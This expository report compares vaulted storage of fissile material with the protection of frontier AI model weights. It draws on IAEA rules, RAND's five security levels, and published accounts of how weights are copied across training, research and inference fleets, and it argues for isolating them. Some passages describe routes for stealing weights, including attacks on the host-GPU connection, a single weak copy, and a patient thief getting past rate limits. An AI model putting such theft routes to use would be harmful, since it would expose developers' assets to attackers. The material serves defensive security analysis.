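# Constant Use of Frontier Model Weights and Vaulted Storage of Fissile Material

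## How fissile material is stored and what model weights are

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. States guard the kinds usable in weapons more closely than almost anything else they own. Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. A single theft of either could do grave harm, and the owner may have no way to reverse it. Most of the world's weapons-usable material can stay in storage for years without losing its value to the state that holds it, but a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) is worth little to its developer unless it runs.

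### Fissile material and the crude bomb

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fissile Materials Basics* explains that when a slow neutron strikes a fissile nucleus, the nucleus can split, releasing energy and one or more new neutrons. Under the right conditions, those neutrons split more nuclei and the reaction sustains itself. The two most important fissile isotopes are uranium-235 and plutonium-239 (isotopes of an element differ only in their number of neutrons). Natural uranium contains less than one percent uranium-235, so a state that wants weapons-usable uranium must raise that share through enrichment. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) is at least 20 percent uranium-235. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and a chemical plant must then separate it from the spent fuel.

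Friess, Kütt and colleagues point out in *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* that every nuclear explosive, from the simplest fission bomb to a thermonuclear warhead, needs material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Enriching or separating this material is a large industrial undertaking, so a terrorist group would much more plausibly steal it than make it. Case Lackner and Kara (2025) judge in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* that a non-state group probably could not build a modern weapon. Such a group could possibly build a crude device from public information, which leaves access to the material as the main obstacle.

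International rules put the most dangerous quantities in Category I. For fresh (unirradiated) material, Case Lackner and Kara give the thresholds as 2 kilograms of plutonium or 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Two kilograms of plutonium metal takes up about 100 cubic centimeters, less than half a cup. A person could carry that out of a building, which is why so many of the rules below concern the staff.

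### The rules for material at rest

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that inspects civilian nuclear programs, also publishes security guidance. The guidance is not binding, but many states use it to meet treaty obligations that are. Its core is a set of 2011 recommendations, INFCIRC/225/Revision 5. The IAEA is now revising them, and NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, has published proposals for the new text. The IAEA's *Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* explains how to carry out the 2011 recommendations and covers material in use as well as in storage.

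*Establishing a System for Control of Nuclear Material for Nuclear Security Purposes*, the IAEA's 2019 technical guidance, gives the clearest storage rules. They apply to each item, meaning a discrete container or piece of material that the operator can identify individually. A Category I item should be kept in a strong room or hardened enclosure when nobody is processing it. Additional controls, such as the two-person rule, apply whenever staff open, close or work inside the room, and whenever the item is outside it.

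Under the two-person rule, both people must have an unobstructed view of each other and of the material, and be trained to recognize an incorrect or unauthorized action. The IAEA suggests backing the rule with hardware, such as a door lock that only two authorized people together can open. Where a door needs two keys or combinations, no one person should have access to both.

Only people on an approved list may enter, and they may enter a Category I store only in pairs. The operator checks the trustworthiness of its staff as thoroughly as the material warrants, and promptly withdraws access from anyone who changes jobs or leaves. The IAEA asks for a schedule of activities in each storage or processing area, a list of everyone who will need to enter, and a record afterwards of who did what and when.

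Each area also has a named custodian who is responsible for its material and should not be responsible for a second area. Whoever handles material should not also update its records. Otherwise one person could take some and then alter the records to hide the loss.

Seals, which the IAEA calls tamper-indicating devices, go on containers, doors and safes. A seal shows whether anyone has opened the container since the last check, but it does not stop a thief. Because staff can rely on an intact seal instead of measuring the contents again at every inventory, seals have to be hard to forge. Each one carries a unique number, two people together apply, verify, remove and destroy it, and the operator locks up the unused ones. According to the IAEA, if an insider defeats a seal, takes part of the contents and alters the records without anyone noticing, the theft comes to light only when someone next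 measures the material or takes a physical inventory.

### Why rarer access is safer

Most of these rules apply when someone opens a door, breaks a seal or moves a container. Each opening, each movement and each additional person creates another opportunity for material to leave, so minimizing access reduces the risk even if nothing else improves.

The chance of a theft rises with the number of times the material is accessed. If each access carries an independent chance *p* of a successful theft, the chance of at least one theft in *n* accesses is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which is close to *n* times *p* while that product is small. Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is one in 100,000. A vault that staff open once a month has 120 openings in ten years, and the chance of a theft in that time is about 0.12 percent. If staff open it a hundred times a day, there are 365,000 openings in ten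 years, and the chance is about 97 percent.

Real occasions are neither independent nor equally dangerous. One corrupt custodian can compromise many of them, and a well-rehearsed daily routine may be safer per occasion than a rare, improvised one. Still, the formula separates two ways to reduce risk. An operator can lower *n* by allowing access less often, or lower *p* by monitoring each access more closely.

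Opening a store less often gives people fewer chances to remove material without authorization, and it also makes each attempt easier to detect. Any movement in a store that should be empty is a reason for an alarm, whereas the IAEA warns that motion detectors may be of little use in a busy processing area during working hours. Seals likewise suit material that is in storage or that nobody needs to access immediately.

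### How much of the world's material is at rest

People usually picture fissile material as mostly locked away. The best public figures come from the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (IPFM, 2026) estimates that the world had about 1,810 tonnes of unirradiated highly enriched uranium (HEU) and separated plutonium at the beginning of 2025.

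| Material | Tonnes | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| HEU in weapons or available for them | about 1,100 | Warheads and military reserves |
| HEU not available for weapons | about 140 | Stocks for naval and research reactors; US material awaiting dilution; about 4 tonnes in states without nuclear weapons |
| Plutonium in weapons or available for them | about 140 | Russia about 88, United States 38.4, all others far less |
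| Plutonium not available for weapons | about 430 | Mainly the United Kingdom (116.8), Russia (about 106), France (99.5), the United States (49.4) and Japan (44.4) |

About two-thirds of the total is therefore in weapons or available for them. "Available" refers to the material's legal status, not its location. According to IPFM's *Fissile material stocks*, the weapons figures for the United States and the United Kingdom are based on official data, but many of the others are non-governmental estimates, often with large uncertainties.

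Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that 12,187 nuclear warheads existed in January 2026. About a third of them, 4,012, were deployed with missiles and aircraft, and a little over half of those were on high alert. Another 5,700 or so were in central storage, and the remaining 2,400 or so were retired Russian and American weapons awaiting dismantlement. The fissile material in deployed warheads is not kept in a strong room, but it stays sealed inside weapons under military guard.

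Naval fuel is harder to account for. The Institute for Science and International Security (2015) found that the United States held about 110 tonnes of fresh HEU in reserve for naval reactors, but could not make a similar breakdown for the other nuclear powers. IPFM's totals count only unirradiated uranium, so they exclude fuel already in use in submarines.

Civilian plutonium comes closest to sitting untouched in a vault. Britain no longer separates plutonium from spent fuel, and IPFM's *2024 civilian plutonium and HEU declarations submitted to IAEA* (2026) records that the stock it owns did not change between 2023 and 2024. Britain stores 140.9 tonnes in total, including 24.1 tonnes for foreign owners. Russia keeps 25 tonnes of plutonium from its weapons program in a purpose-built store at Mayak and another 15 tonnes at Zheleznogorsk, according to Kristensen and Korda.

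Some material does move. IPFM reports that Russia burns civilian plutonium in its breeder reactors, that India has set aside about 10 tonnes for the same purpose, and that the United States continues to dilute surplus HEU. India and Pakistan are still producing material for military use, and Israel probably is too.

Fissile material is "mostly locked away" in the sense that most of the tonnage sits in warheads, reserves and stores where people seldom handle it, but it is not true that nearly all of it lies in strong rooms. IPFM sorts material by permitted use, not location, so its figures do not show how much is being processed on a given day. Material in processing matters more than its share of the total suggests, because most thefts whose circumstances are known involved such material.

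### Weights, accelerators, training and inference

A language model is a very long calculation that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the model's weights, mostly by multiplying and adding, and produces a probability for each possible next token. The weights start out close to random, and training adjusts them. The developer's computers predict the next token in a passage, compare the prediction with the token that actually followed, and shift every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. They repeat this over an enormous body of text. These calculations run on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do many multiplications at once.

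Inference is the use of the finished model. The weights no longer change, but the accelerator chips need them to compute every token, so the weights must stay in the chips' memory, in a form the chips can compute with, for as long as the model is in service. An ordinary safe can therefore hold a backup copy but not the copy in use.

RAND (2024), an American research organization, identified the weights as the part of an AI system most worth protecting, because they are the product of everything expensive that goes into building it. It cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a model of that generation cost under half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief who has the weights avoids the cost of training and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the architecture, the plan of the calculation,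 but may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

Frontier model weights run to terabytes, which in RAND's view makes an unauthorized copy easier to notice or prevent. But users expect the model to be online at all hours, which limits how far a developer can isolate it. Even so, few uses require direct access, meaning the ability to read or copy the weights themselves. A customer sends text in and gets text back, and the weights stay where they are.

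A careful inventory will reveal a theft of plutonium but not a theft of model weights, because the thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place. Once copies are circulating, the owner cannot recover the loss. By RAND's count, this had already happened at least once, and arguably twice, to a model that was among the most capable of its time.

### RAND's five Security Levels

To give developers and governments a common scale, RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and defined five levels by the attacker that a system can withstand:

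- **SL1:** likely stops amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers and attackers who try every target at random.
- **SL2:** likely stops most opportunistic attacks by professionals who put in moderate effort or have no particular target.
- **SL3:** likely stops cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees.
- **SL4:** likely stops most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, of the kind they can mount more than a hundred times a year.
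- **SL5:** could plausibly stop most of the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority.

Many of RAND's recommendations at each security level minimize access to the weights. At SL2, the developer moves all copies onto a limited number of monitored systems. SL3 authorizes fewer people and restricts them to software that makes copying hard. SL4 isolates the stored weights and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave. SL5 is very close to keeping fissile material in a strong room, with the weights on a network that has no outside connection and rules strict enough that even an approved person could not carry much data out of the room.

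However, the SL5 description opens with the words "except for production use", and production use is why the developer built the model. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that serving a model to users at that level would take further research and development. In the earlier arithmetic, a vault works mainly by keeping *n* low, which an owner can hardly do with a model that serves the public around the clock. That leaves open how far access can be minimized when the asset must be in use all the time.

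## Where the weights are while a model is trained, studied and served

The custodian of a vault knows how many containers it holds and who last opened the door. The comparable measure for a model is its access footprint, meaning all the machines, sites, software and people through which someone could reach the weights at a given time. For a large model in service, the footprint includes thousands of chips, often in other companies' buildings, and it can change within a day.

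RAND distinguishes five environments in which a developer has to protect a model. In the table below, "basis" shows whether developers have published the information or it is only inferred.

| Environment | Where the weights sit | How long one version stays | Outsiders within reach | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Thousands of accelerators and saved checkpoints; later also inference machines, sometimes in other regions | Minutes to hours | Cloud operators; sometimes a hired inference company | Documented for several developers |
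| Research on the trained model | Machines from the training or serving fleet | As long as the experiment runs | Cloud operators | Partly documented |
| Internal deployment (the developer's own use) | Often the same system that serves customers | As long as staff use that version | Cloud operators | One documented case |
| Public service through an interface | Many full copies, often in several clouds | As long as the model is on offer | Cloud operators and possibly their other tenants | Suppliers documented, number of copies inferred |
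| On-premises deployment | Another organization's machines | As long as that organization keeps them | That organization's administrators | Mostly inferred |

Laboratories that keep their weights secret disclose little about where they put them. Many of the detailed figures come from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two Chinese developers that let anyone download their models, or from companies that write training software. Their layouts show how weights are arranged when speed and cost are the priorities. A closed laboratory might accept a slower arrangement for secrecy, but it faces the same limits on chip memory.

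### Why one copy takes several chips and a service takes many copies

DeepSeek-R1, a model from 2025, has 671 billion weights, which take up 671 gigabytes at one byte each. An Nvidia H200, a common data-center GPU, has 141 gigabytes of memory. Five H200s have just enough memory for the weights, but the chips also need room for the intermediate results of every conversation in progress. The *DeepSeek R1* setup guide for vLLM, a popular open-source program that runs models, therefore uses eight H200s by default.

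The software divides the weights among the eight chips. For every token, each chip does its part of the calculation and exchanges results with the others. A "copy" of a large model is thus a group of chips that together hold all the weights, and a thief who could read only one chip would get only part of the model.

One copy of the weights can serve only a limited number of people at once. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes how open-source developers reproduced DeepSeek's inference system on 12 machines with eight GPUs each. They measured about 22,300 output tokens per second per machine. If each user receives 50 tokens a second, one machine could serve about 450 people at once, and 100,000 simultaneous users would need more than 220 such machines.

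The LMSYS system also separates reading the user's prompt from writing the answer, because the two jobs strain the hardware in different ways. Both jobs run the whole model, so each needs a full copy of the weights. *Inference Serving Configurations*, a list of 2026 setups from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, includes one that runs the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on eight GPUs. Two pairs of GPUs read prompts and a group of four writes answers, which implies three full copies of the weights.

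Starting another copy of a model takes very little time. Software can load the weights from a disk, from the host computer's memory, or from a copy that is already running. *FlashBoot* (2026) describes a system that clones a running copy directly from GPU to GPU within a rack, in under a second according to its title. Any running copy can therefore be the source for the next one, without anyone fetching the weights from a protected store.

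In all five environments, the weights are decrypted while the model runs. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026), in *CloakLM*, explain that encrypting the chip's memory would make each read too slow to be practical. Even confidential computing, which controls who may read the memory, leaves the weights there unencrypted. Encryption still protects saved checkpoints and, if the developer turns it on, weights in transit.

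### Training sends the weights out again and again

The weights come closest to staying in one place during pretraining, the first and longest part of training. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 GPUs (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2025). Pretraining a more recent model, Beam, took 21.9 days on 6,144 GPUs (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). The developer saves the weights at intervals so that a hardware failure does not destroy weeks of work. Each saved checkpoint is a complete set of weights, though one from partway through training is worth less to a thief than the final model.

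Reinforcement learning, which usually follows, spreads the weights much further. The model attempts tasks, a scoring program or a person grades the attempts, and the training machines adjust the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The improved model then makes the next attempts. These attempts, called rollouts, are ordinary inference and take up most of the time. *NeMo-DCR* (2026) cites measurements of Moonshot's Kimi K2, a model with a trillion weights, in which rollouts took 87 percent of each training step, the training itself 10 percent and the transfer of new weights 3 percent.

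Developers therefore give most of the GPUs to inference. Beam's reinforcement learning ran for about four weeks on about 10,500 GPUs, with 3.9 to 5.4 inference GPUs for every training GPU. If that total includes both kinds, between 8,400 and 8,900 GPUs ran the model and the rest trained it. The report does not give the number of GPUs per copy, but even if each copy filled a 72-GPU rack, there would have been more than a hundred copies. A separate fleet in more than 20 clusters ran the sandboxes in which the model carried out its tasks. Those machines do not need the weights, so they add no copies.

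The inference machines need new weights after each training step, because attempts by an outdated model are less useful for improving the current one. ByteDance's production systems typically update the weights every few minutes to every few tens of minutes, and at full scale each update sends terabytes of weights to thousands of GPUs. *TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the software the company built for this. A machine that needs the latest version queries a central server to find which other machines have it, then reads the weights directly from one of their GPUs. Once the transfer finishes, the receiving machine can supply others.

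In their largest test, Ye and colleagues used a dummy model with a trillion weights on 1,024 GPUs, and each copy took up 16 GPUs. The training GPUs also generated rollouts, so the test had 64 complete copies, 48 on training machines and 16 on machines that did only inference.

Moonshot has published its own transfer software, *Checkpoint Engine*, which also keeps the weights in the host computers' memory and broadcasts them from there to the GPUs. The table compares these two systems with figures from NeMo-DCR and from *Miles v0.1* (2026), which presents an open training framework. All the times are for models with about a trillion weights.

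| Source | Transfer | Time |
|---|---|---|
| *Checkpoint Engine* | Kimi K2 to 16 copies on 256 GPUs | 21.5 seconds |
| *Checkpoint Engine* | Kimi K2 across thousands of GPUs | about 20 seconds |
| *Miles v0.1* | Full broadcast of Kimi K2 | almost a minute |
| Ye and colleagues | Dummy model to 256 inference GPUs | 3.1 seconds on average |
| *NeMo-DCR* | Between clusters, estimated | 87.5 minutes by a reference method, 2.5 to 5 minutes by its own |

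These times come from different hardware, so they cannot be used to rank the systems, but they show that a training cluster's internal network can deliver an entire trillion-weight model in seconds. RAND counted the size of the weights as an aid to defenders. Size does little to hinder moving the weights inside the cluster, though it still matters wherever data leaves the cluster.

Over a four-week campaign, updating every ten minutes would take about 4,000 rounds of transfers, each reaching every inference copy. Kimi K2's training steps took much longer, up to 3.9 hours in the measurements that NeMo-DCR cites, and at that pace there would be about 170 rounds in the same period. With ten-minute updates, *n* in the earlier calculation for vault openings would be in the thousands, or in the hundreds of thousands if each delivery to each copy counts separately. But nobody opens a door or handles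 anything during a transfer. The same code runs each time. The risk depends mostly on whether someone has tampered with that code or with a machine that receives the weights, in which case the first transfer may be enough for a theft.

Jain and colleagues describe training as the less exposed phase, in which short-lived weights stay within a few tightly managed clusters. That description fits pretraining better than recent reinforcement learning. ByteDance also runs rollouts on spot machines, which are spare capacity that the cluster can take back at any moment. The cluster then kills the job without a grace period, so the job cannot erase the weights itself and the cluster has to clear the memory. Some of ByteDance's rollouts run in a different data center from the training.

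Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, went further when it trained a trillion-weight model based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor hired another company, Fireworks AI, to run the inference for reinforcement learning. After every training step, Cursor's machines uploaded the weight changes to a shared storage bucket in Amazon's cloud. Inference clusters in the United States and Europe each downloaded the changes and rebuilt the full model, with no direct connection to the training cluster.

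A single training step changes the weights only slightly, so the compressed changes came to a few gigabytes instead of a terabyte. A defender could therefore cap outgoing data at a level that lets updates through but slows the removal of a full copy. At five gigabytes a step, sending out a terabyte would take 200 steps. The cap would not protect against someone who already had one full version and could read the updates, and every inference cluster in this arrangement has both.

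### Research and internal use share the same machines

RAND uses "research environment" mainly to mean work on large trained models, such as fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model further on new examples. Full fine-tuning produces another complete set of weights, nearly as valuable as the original. Ten experiments can leave ten such sets in storage, and the developer has to protect each one until someone deletes it. No developer's account gives a total for these variants, which are probably the easiest part of the footprint to lose track of. The number of researchers who can read the weights directly, rather than only send the model inputs, varies with the kind of research.

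RAND lists research, internal use and public service as separate environments, but developers do not always give them separate machines. Poolside, a developer of coding models, runs one inference system for automated evaluations, the company's internal use, customers' requests and reinforcement learning rollouts, according to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026). During a reinforcement learning run, the training machines send new weights directly from GPU to GPU to every inference copy in the run after every two updates.

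DeepSeek uses all its inference machines to serve users during the day, when demand is highest, and switches some of them to research and training at night. Each time Cursor tests a partly trained model, it borrows GPUs and copies that version of the weights to them from another region.

Sharing hardware between environments saves money, since idle accelerators are expensive, but it makes it harder to apply stricter rules to one environment than to another. If a researcher's experimental code runs at night on a machine that serves customers by day, the machine needs protection against both the researcher's mistakes and attacks by customers. A developer could instead give each environment its own hardware, but some of it would sit idle.

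A company employee who uses the model through a chat window has no more direct access to the weights than a customer does, but the engineers who maintain the servers have more.

### Public service runs on other companies' hardware

Weights stay unchanged and in place longest when a model is serving the public. The same copy may stay in a chip's memory for weeks while it answers millions of requests. RAND also counts two features as part of this environment. Some services report the probability the model assigned to each possible token, and some let customers fine-tune their own version. Neither feature gives customers direct access to the weights, though fine-tuning adds more variants for the developer to store.

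Much of the hardware belongs to companies other than the model's developer. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gets most of its computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to its stock market prospectus, as reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Between May and October 2026 it also signed deals with SpaceX, worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, for access to Nvidia GPUs that SpaceX owns. Anthropic's own software assigns work across four families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD.

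Anthropic's three main cloud suppliers are also its competitors, investors and customers. The prospectus warns that they could learn about Anthropic's business from its computing needs, though this concern is about commercial information and not specifically the weights.

Anthropic now plans its own data centers, under the name Anthropic Direct. Its partners will provide the sites and power, manage the buildings, and lease the computing capacity to Anthropic. The company would no longer depend on a competitor's cloud there, but another company's staff would still have physical access to the machines.

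The prospectus documents contracts but does not give the location of any particular model. However, Claude cannot run without its weights, so every site that serves it must hold at least one full copy, in a form suited to the site's chips. The four chip families also require several versions of the low-level software that loads the weights, and a flaw in any version could expose a copy.

Renting out a machine does not automatically give the cloud company's staff a way to read what is on it. Jain and colleagues draw the boundary this way: the developer controls its virtual machine and the software inside it, while the cloud operator controls the physical chips, the cables and the network around them. They identify three positions from which an outsider might reach the weights:

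- another customer's machine, or a compromised server, on the same network;
- another customer's GPU on the same high-speed links between chips;
- a person with physical access who attaches equipment to the server.

Jain and colleagues cite two laboratory attacks on the connection between a host computer and its GPU. One reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording the traffic, and the other copied GPU memory through the connection's idle capacity. These attacks show that a route exists, but not that anyone could use it unnoticed in a guarded data center against a model that spans many chips. Confidential computing would close some of these routes, but Jain and colleagues judge that most inference today runs without it, partly because it adds a delay of roughly 10 to 20 percent.

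### How many copies are live at once

No leading closed laboratory has published a count of its live copies. The best starting point is DeepSeek's account of its service, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. Over 24 hours on February 27 and 28, 2025, the company's V3 and R1 models together occupied 278 machines at the peak and 226.75 on average. Each machine had eight H800 GPUs, so the peak was 2,224 GPUs.

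An estimate also needs the number of machines per copy. The LMSYS reproduction of DeepSeek's system used 12 machines, some for reading prompts and the others for writing answers. If each of these two groups held one full copy, there was a copy for every six machines. Then:

- at the peak, 278 ÷ 6 ≈ 46 copies;
- on average, 226.75 ÷ 6 ≈ 38 copies.

DeepSeek reported the machine totals, but the figure of six machines per copy is an assumption based on other engineers' work with slightly different GPUs. The result depends heavily on this assumption. If DeepSeek spread each copy over 12 machines, the peak would be about 23 copies. A machine with eight 80-gigabyte H800s has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, slightly too little for 671 gigabytes of weights, so each copy needed at least two machines and there cannot have been more than 139 copies.

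The most reasonable reading is a few dozen copies, split between two models of the same size. This count excludes saved checkpoints, any copies in the host computers' memory, and whatever the researchers were using at night.

This was a modest fleet by 2026 standards, since Beam's pretraining alone used nearly three times as many GPUs. With the same number of machines per copy, a service ten times the size of DeepSeek's would have several hundred live copies. Chips with more memory would raise that number because each copy would need fewer chips, and larger models would lower it.

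The number of copies matters less for security than how they are arranged. Four copies in four companies' data centers, each on a different kind of chip, could give a thief more ways in than forty copies in one guarded building, on identical machines that one team maintains, because the obstacles to stealing each of the forty are much the same. DeepSeek's figures don't show which arrangement a closed laboratory's service resembles, but Anthropic's list of suppliers suggests several companies and several kinds of chip.

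The developer can at least keep track of its own copies. ByteDance's transfer software keeps a current list of every machine that offers a given version, so that other machines can find the nearest source. A security team could check such a list for machines that should not be there, much as a nuclear operator uses an inventory. The list would not reveal copies made outside the system.

### Installation at another organization

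In an on-premises deployment, a separate organization keeps the weights on its own machines and decrypts them whenever it runs the model. Its administrators control the building, the network and the staff who maintain the servers. RAND lists this arrangement among the environments a developer has to protect, although the developer has the least control there.

Cursor's use of Fireworks AI comes close to it, since Fireworks' clusters rebuilt the full model after every training step. But that arrangement was for a training run, and Cursor decided when to send out each new version. An organization that installs a finished model can keep the same weights for years and may never need to contact the developer again.

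Unless the hardware prevents copying, the developer has to rely on a contract and on the other organization's security. The developer may know how many copies it delivered, but it has no direct way to know how many exist now. It also cannot confirm that the organization has deleted its copies when the contract ends.

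## The case for keeping weights as isolated as fissile material

A developer cannot guard every copy of its model unless it knows where they all are. The most direct response is to keep fewer copies in fewer places, with fewer ways to reach them, and to give up whatever uses this rules out. In *The Blind Spot in AI Governance*, Arguello calls model weights the "fissile core" of AI. She mainly objects to publishing weights, because nobody has a kill switch for a model that anyone can download, but the same concern applies to stolen weights.

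### Why one weak copy is enough

A thief who robs one plutonium store gets only the material kept there, while a thief who copies a model's weights from one site gets the whole model. RAND points out that a thief can still take the model if one copy is less secure, however well the developer guards the others.

Suppose a developer keeps copies of a model's weights at five sites. The chance of a theft is 1 percent a year at four of them and 20 percent at the fifth, where security is poor. If the chances are independent, the developer has a 23 percent chance of at least one theft within the year. Perfect security at the four good sites would lower that only to 20 percent, but closing the fifth would lower it to about 4 percent. Spreading plutonium over several stores at least limits how much one thief can take, whereas a thief who copies the weights at any site gets the whole model. On this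 point, the argument for having few sites is stronger for weights than for plutonium.

Every program or cable through which someone can reach the weights also adds to the attack surface, the places where an attacker can look for a flaw. RAND expects capable states to know of several unreported flaws in widely used software at any time. Even in OpenSSL, a leading program for encrypting internet traffic, researchers reported 21 high-severity flaws in nine years. Removing a connection stops attackers from reaching the flaws it exposes, including those the security team doesn't know about and so can't repair.

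### How isolation tightens from SL2 to SL5

The benchmarks that RAND published in 2024 turn this reasoning into requirements. Each level keeps the rules of the levels below it.

| Level | Where the weights may sit | What may leave | Physical access |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | Servers only, never laptops | Weights cross public networks only in encrypted form | Guards; a log of visitors |
| SL3 | A few centrally managed locations, on machines with no less secure use | A full copy, if several people including a senior executive approve it | Two locked doors or checkpoints on every path; frequent sweeps for intruders |
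| SL4 | Protected setups, physically separate from everything else | Data up to a hardware limit, for example 5 percent of the weights' size per year | Nobody enters without further approval, even in pairs; no phones or laptops |
| SL5 | A network with no outside connection, or sealed devices that cannot output the weights | From the network, at most 50 gigabytes a month, after review by several people | Armed guards; nobody works alone |

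Central storage comes first because a developer can only control the copies it knows about. At SL2, researchers may still copy the weights to another server if the same rules apply there. SL3 prohibits such copies and any access to the weights by outside services, which would rule out Cursor's arrangement with Fireworks AI.

An SL4 protected setup can be a single machine or a whole data center. RAND suspects that standard cloud services cannot provide one, though a more specialized service might. The limit on outgoing data has to be built into the hardware, for instance with a cable that cannot carry data faster than the limit, so that even an attacker who controls all the software cannot steal the weights any faster.

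The 5 percent figure is only an example, but it shows how severe such a limit could be. For a one-terabyte model it allows 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second. English text takes roughly four bytes per token, so the limit would allow about 400 tokens per second, enough for eight users at 50 tokens each. A single eight-GPU machine in the LMSYS test produced more than fifty times as much. RAND also warns that a thief might settle for a compressed or partial copy of the weights, and advises developers to set such limits as if the weights were at least ten times smaller than they are. Its experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some thought them extremely useful and almost no burden on legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and harmful.

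At SL5, even authorized staff never work alone, as under the two-person rule. Inspectors regularly check the machines for drill holes and replaced cables, and technicians remove cameras, speakers and antennas. If the holder of an encryption key loses it, the data is gone, because a recovery procedure would give a thief another way in. Security ranks above availability, so if the only way to repair a broken system is to plug in an outside device, the system stays down. That rule is easy to follow at a plutonium store, where opening the door a day late does very little harm.

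The monthly allowance of 50 gigabytes would not by itself stop a patient thief, who could take a terabyte of weights in 20 months, or in ten if they were compressed to half that size. Most of the protection comes from the people who examine each disc before it leaves. Discs and other carriers must also hold no more than a hundredth of the weights.

These requirements rest on expert judgment, and the experts agreed less about the higher levels. For SL4 and SL5, opinions ranged from the view that SL3 would already stop any attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Isolation has also failed before, when states infiltrated a nuclear weapons program whose computers had no outside connection. RAND asks for several independent layers of defense rather than isolation alone: two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Each layer should hold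 even if all the others fail.

### What the exception for production covers

The detailed SL5 requirements do not allow weaker protection for a model in production, although the words "except for production use" suggest otherwise. Weights may be kept only on the isolated network or in a sealed device modeled on the hardware security module (HSM). An HSM is a tamper-resistant machine that uses a secret key without revealing it. Organizations that vouch for websites' identities need this kind of protection for their most important keys.

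RAND expected training and much of the research to take place in the isolated network. All production use, whether for the public, for the developer's own staff or at another organization, would take place on sealed devices that could only run the model and allow limited fine-tuning. Staff would load the weights onto these devices inside the isolated network, and no other storage devices could leave it.

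As of 2024, RAND knew of nobody who had built the sealed device. It was unclear whether one device should be able to copy the weights to another when demand rose, how accelerators in training would keep their weights synchronized, or how to prevent an attacker from reconstructing the weights from the model's answers. Training clusters now copy and update weights every few minutes. Production models therefore could not meet SL5 without more research. The exception reflects a missing technology, not a judgment that production weights need less protection. RAND considered the sealed device far more robust than its other approaches, including the isolated network, because it would allow access to the weights only through a few fixed operations.

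Policy researchers' requests suggest that the gap was still open in 2026. In *After Mythos*, a memo on national security, Rosen and Covino urge the White House to speed up standards for high-security AI data centers. They also want a small pilot project to find out whether secure inference is feasible and what it would cost. A developer that insists on SL5 before such devices exist can train and study a model but cannot offer it to the public.

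### Confining the weights to a few guarded sites

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for strict isolation in 2024. He compares the theft of a future model's weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every atomic bomb made at Los Alamos, in the "Lock Down the Labs" section of *Situational Awareness*. He wants data centers to have no outside connection and to be guarded as heavily as the most secure military bases. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified material, and nobody could run any code without a second person's approval.

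He asks for the same protection where the model is in use. He argues that inference fleets will probably be much larger than training clusters and that companies will want to run automated AI researchers on them, so the most valuable weights will be there too. He worries that people underestimate the risk of theft from these fleets. Automated researchers serve the developer, so a fleet of them could work without a public connection, though they would lose access to anything outside the site.

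Aschenbrenner answers the objection that these measures would slow American companies down by calling it a collective action problem. A company that alone accepts a 10 percent slowdown falls behind its competitors. If every American company accepts it, the country keeps 90 percent of its pace and also keeps its lead, which a theft would wipe out. But the 10 percent is an assumption, and the argument depends on the measures working. He cites a security expert who thought China could probably steal the weights from a private company if that were its first priority, whatever the company did. Reducing the chance of theft to a single-digit percentage would take something close to a government project.

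Los Alamos is the usual model for such a project. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes families who arrived there under code names and children who went to school behind fences. Yet Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked there, gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. Isolation protects material better than it protects knowledge. Weights are information too, but a spy cannot memorize a terabyte, so isolation suits them better than it suits a training method that an engineer can remember. Aschenbrenner considers training methods arguably more urgent to protect than weights, and a vault for weights does little to protect those methods.

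A milder proposal would confine the weights without cutting off their users. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how governments could check that others are complying with a treaty. Verifying many possible treaties would require monitoring every running copy of a model. The paper suggests making it very hard for weights to leave a data center and then watching that data center closely.

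They also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside, which is fast enough to send text answers but too slow for joining a training run spread over several sites. The limit is meant to prevent forbidden training, but it would also slow down a thief stealing the weights. It would hinder reinforcement learning spread over several sites, like Cursor's, as well.

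### Models that developers withheld or delayed in 2026

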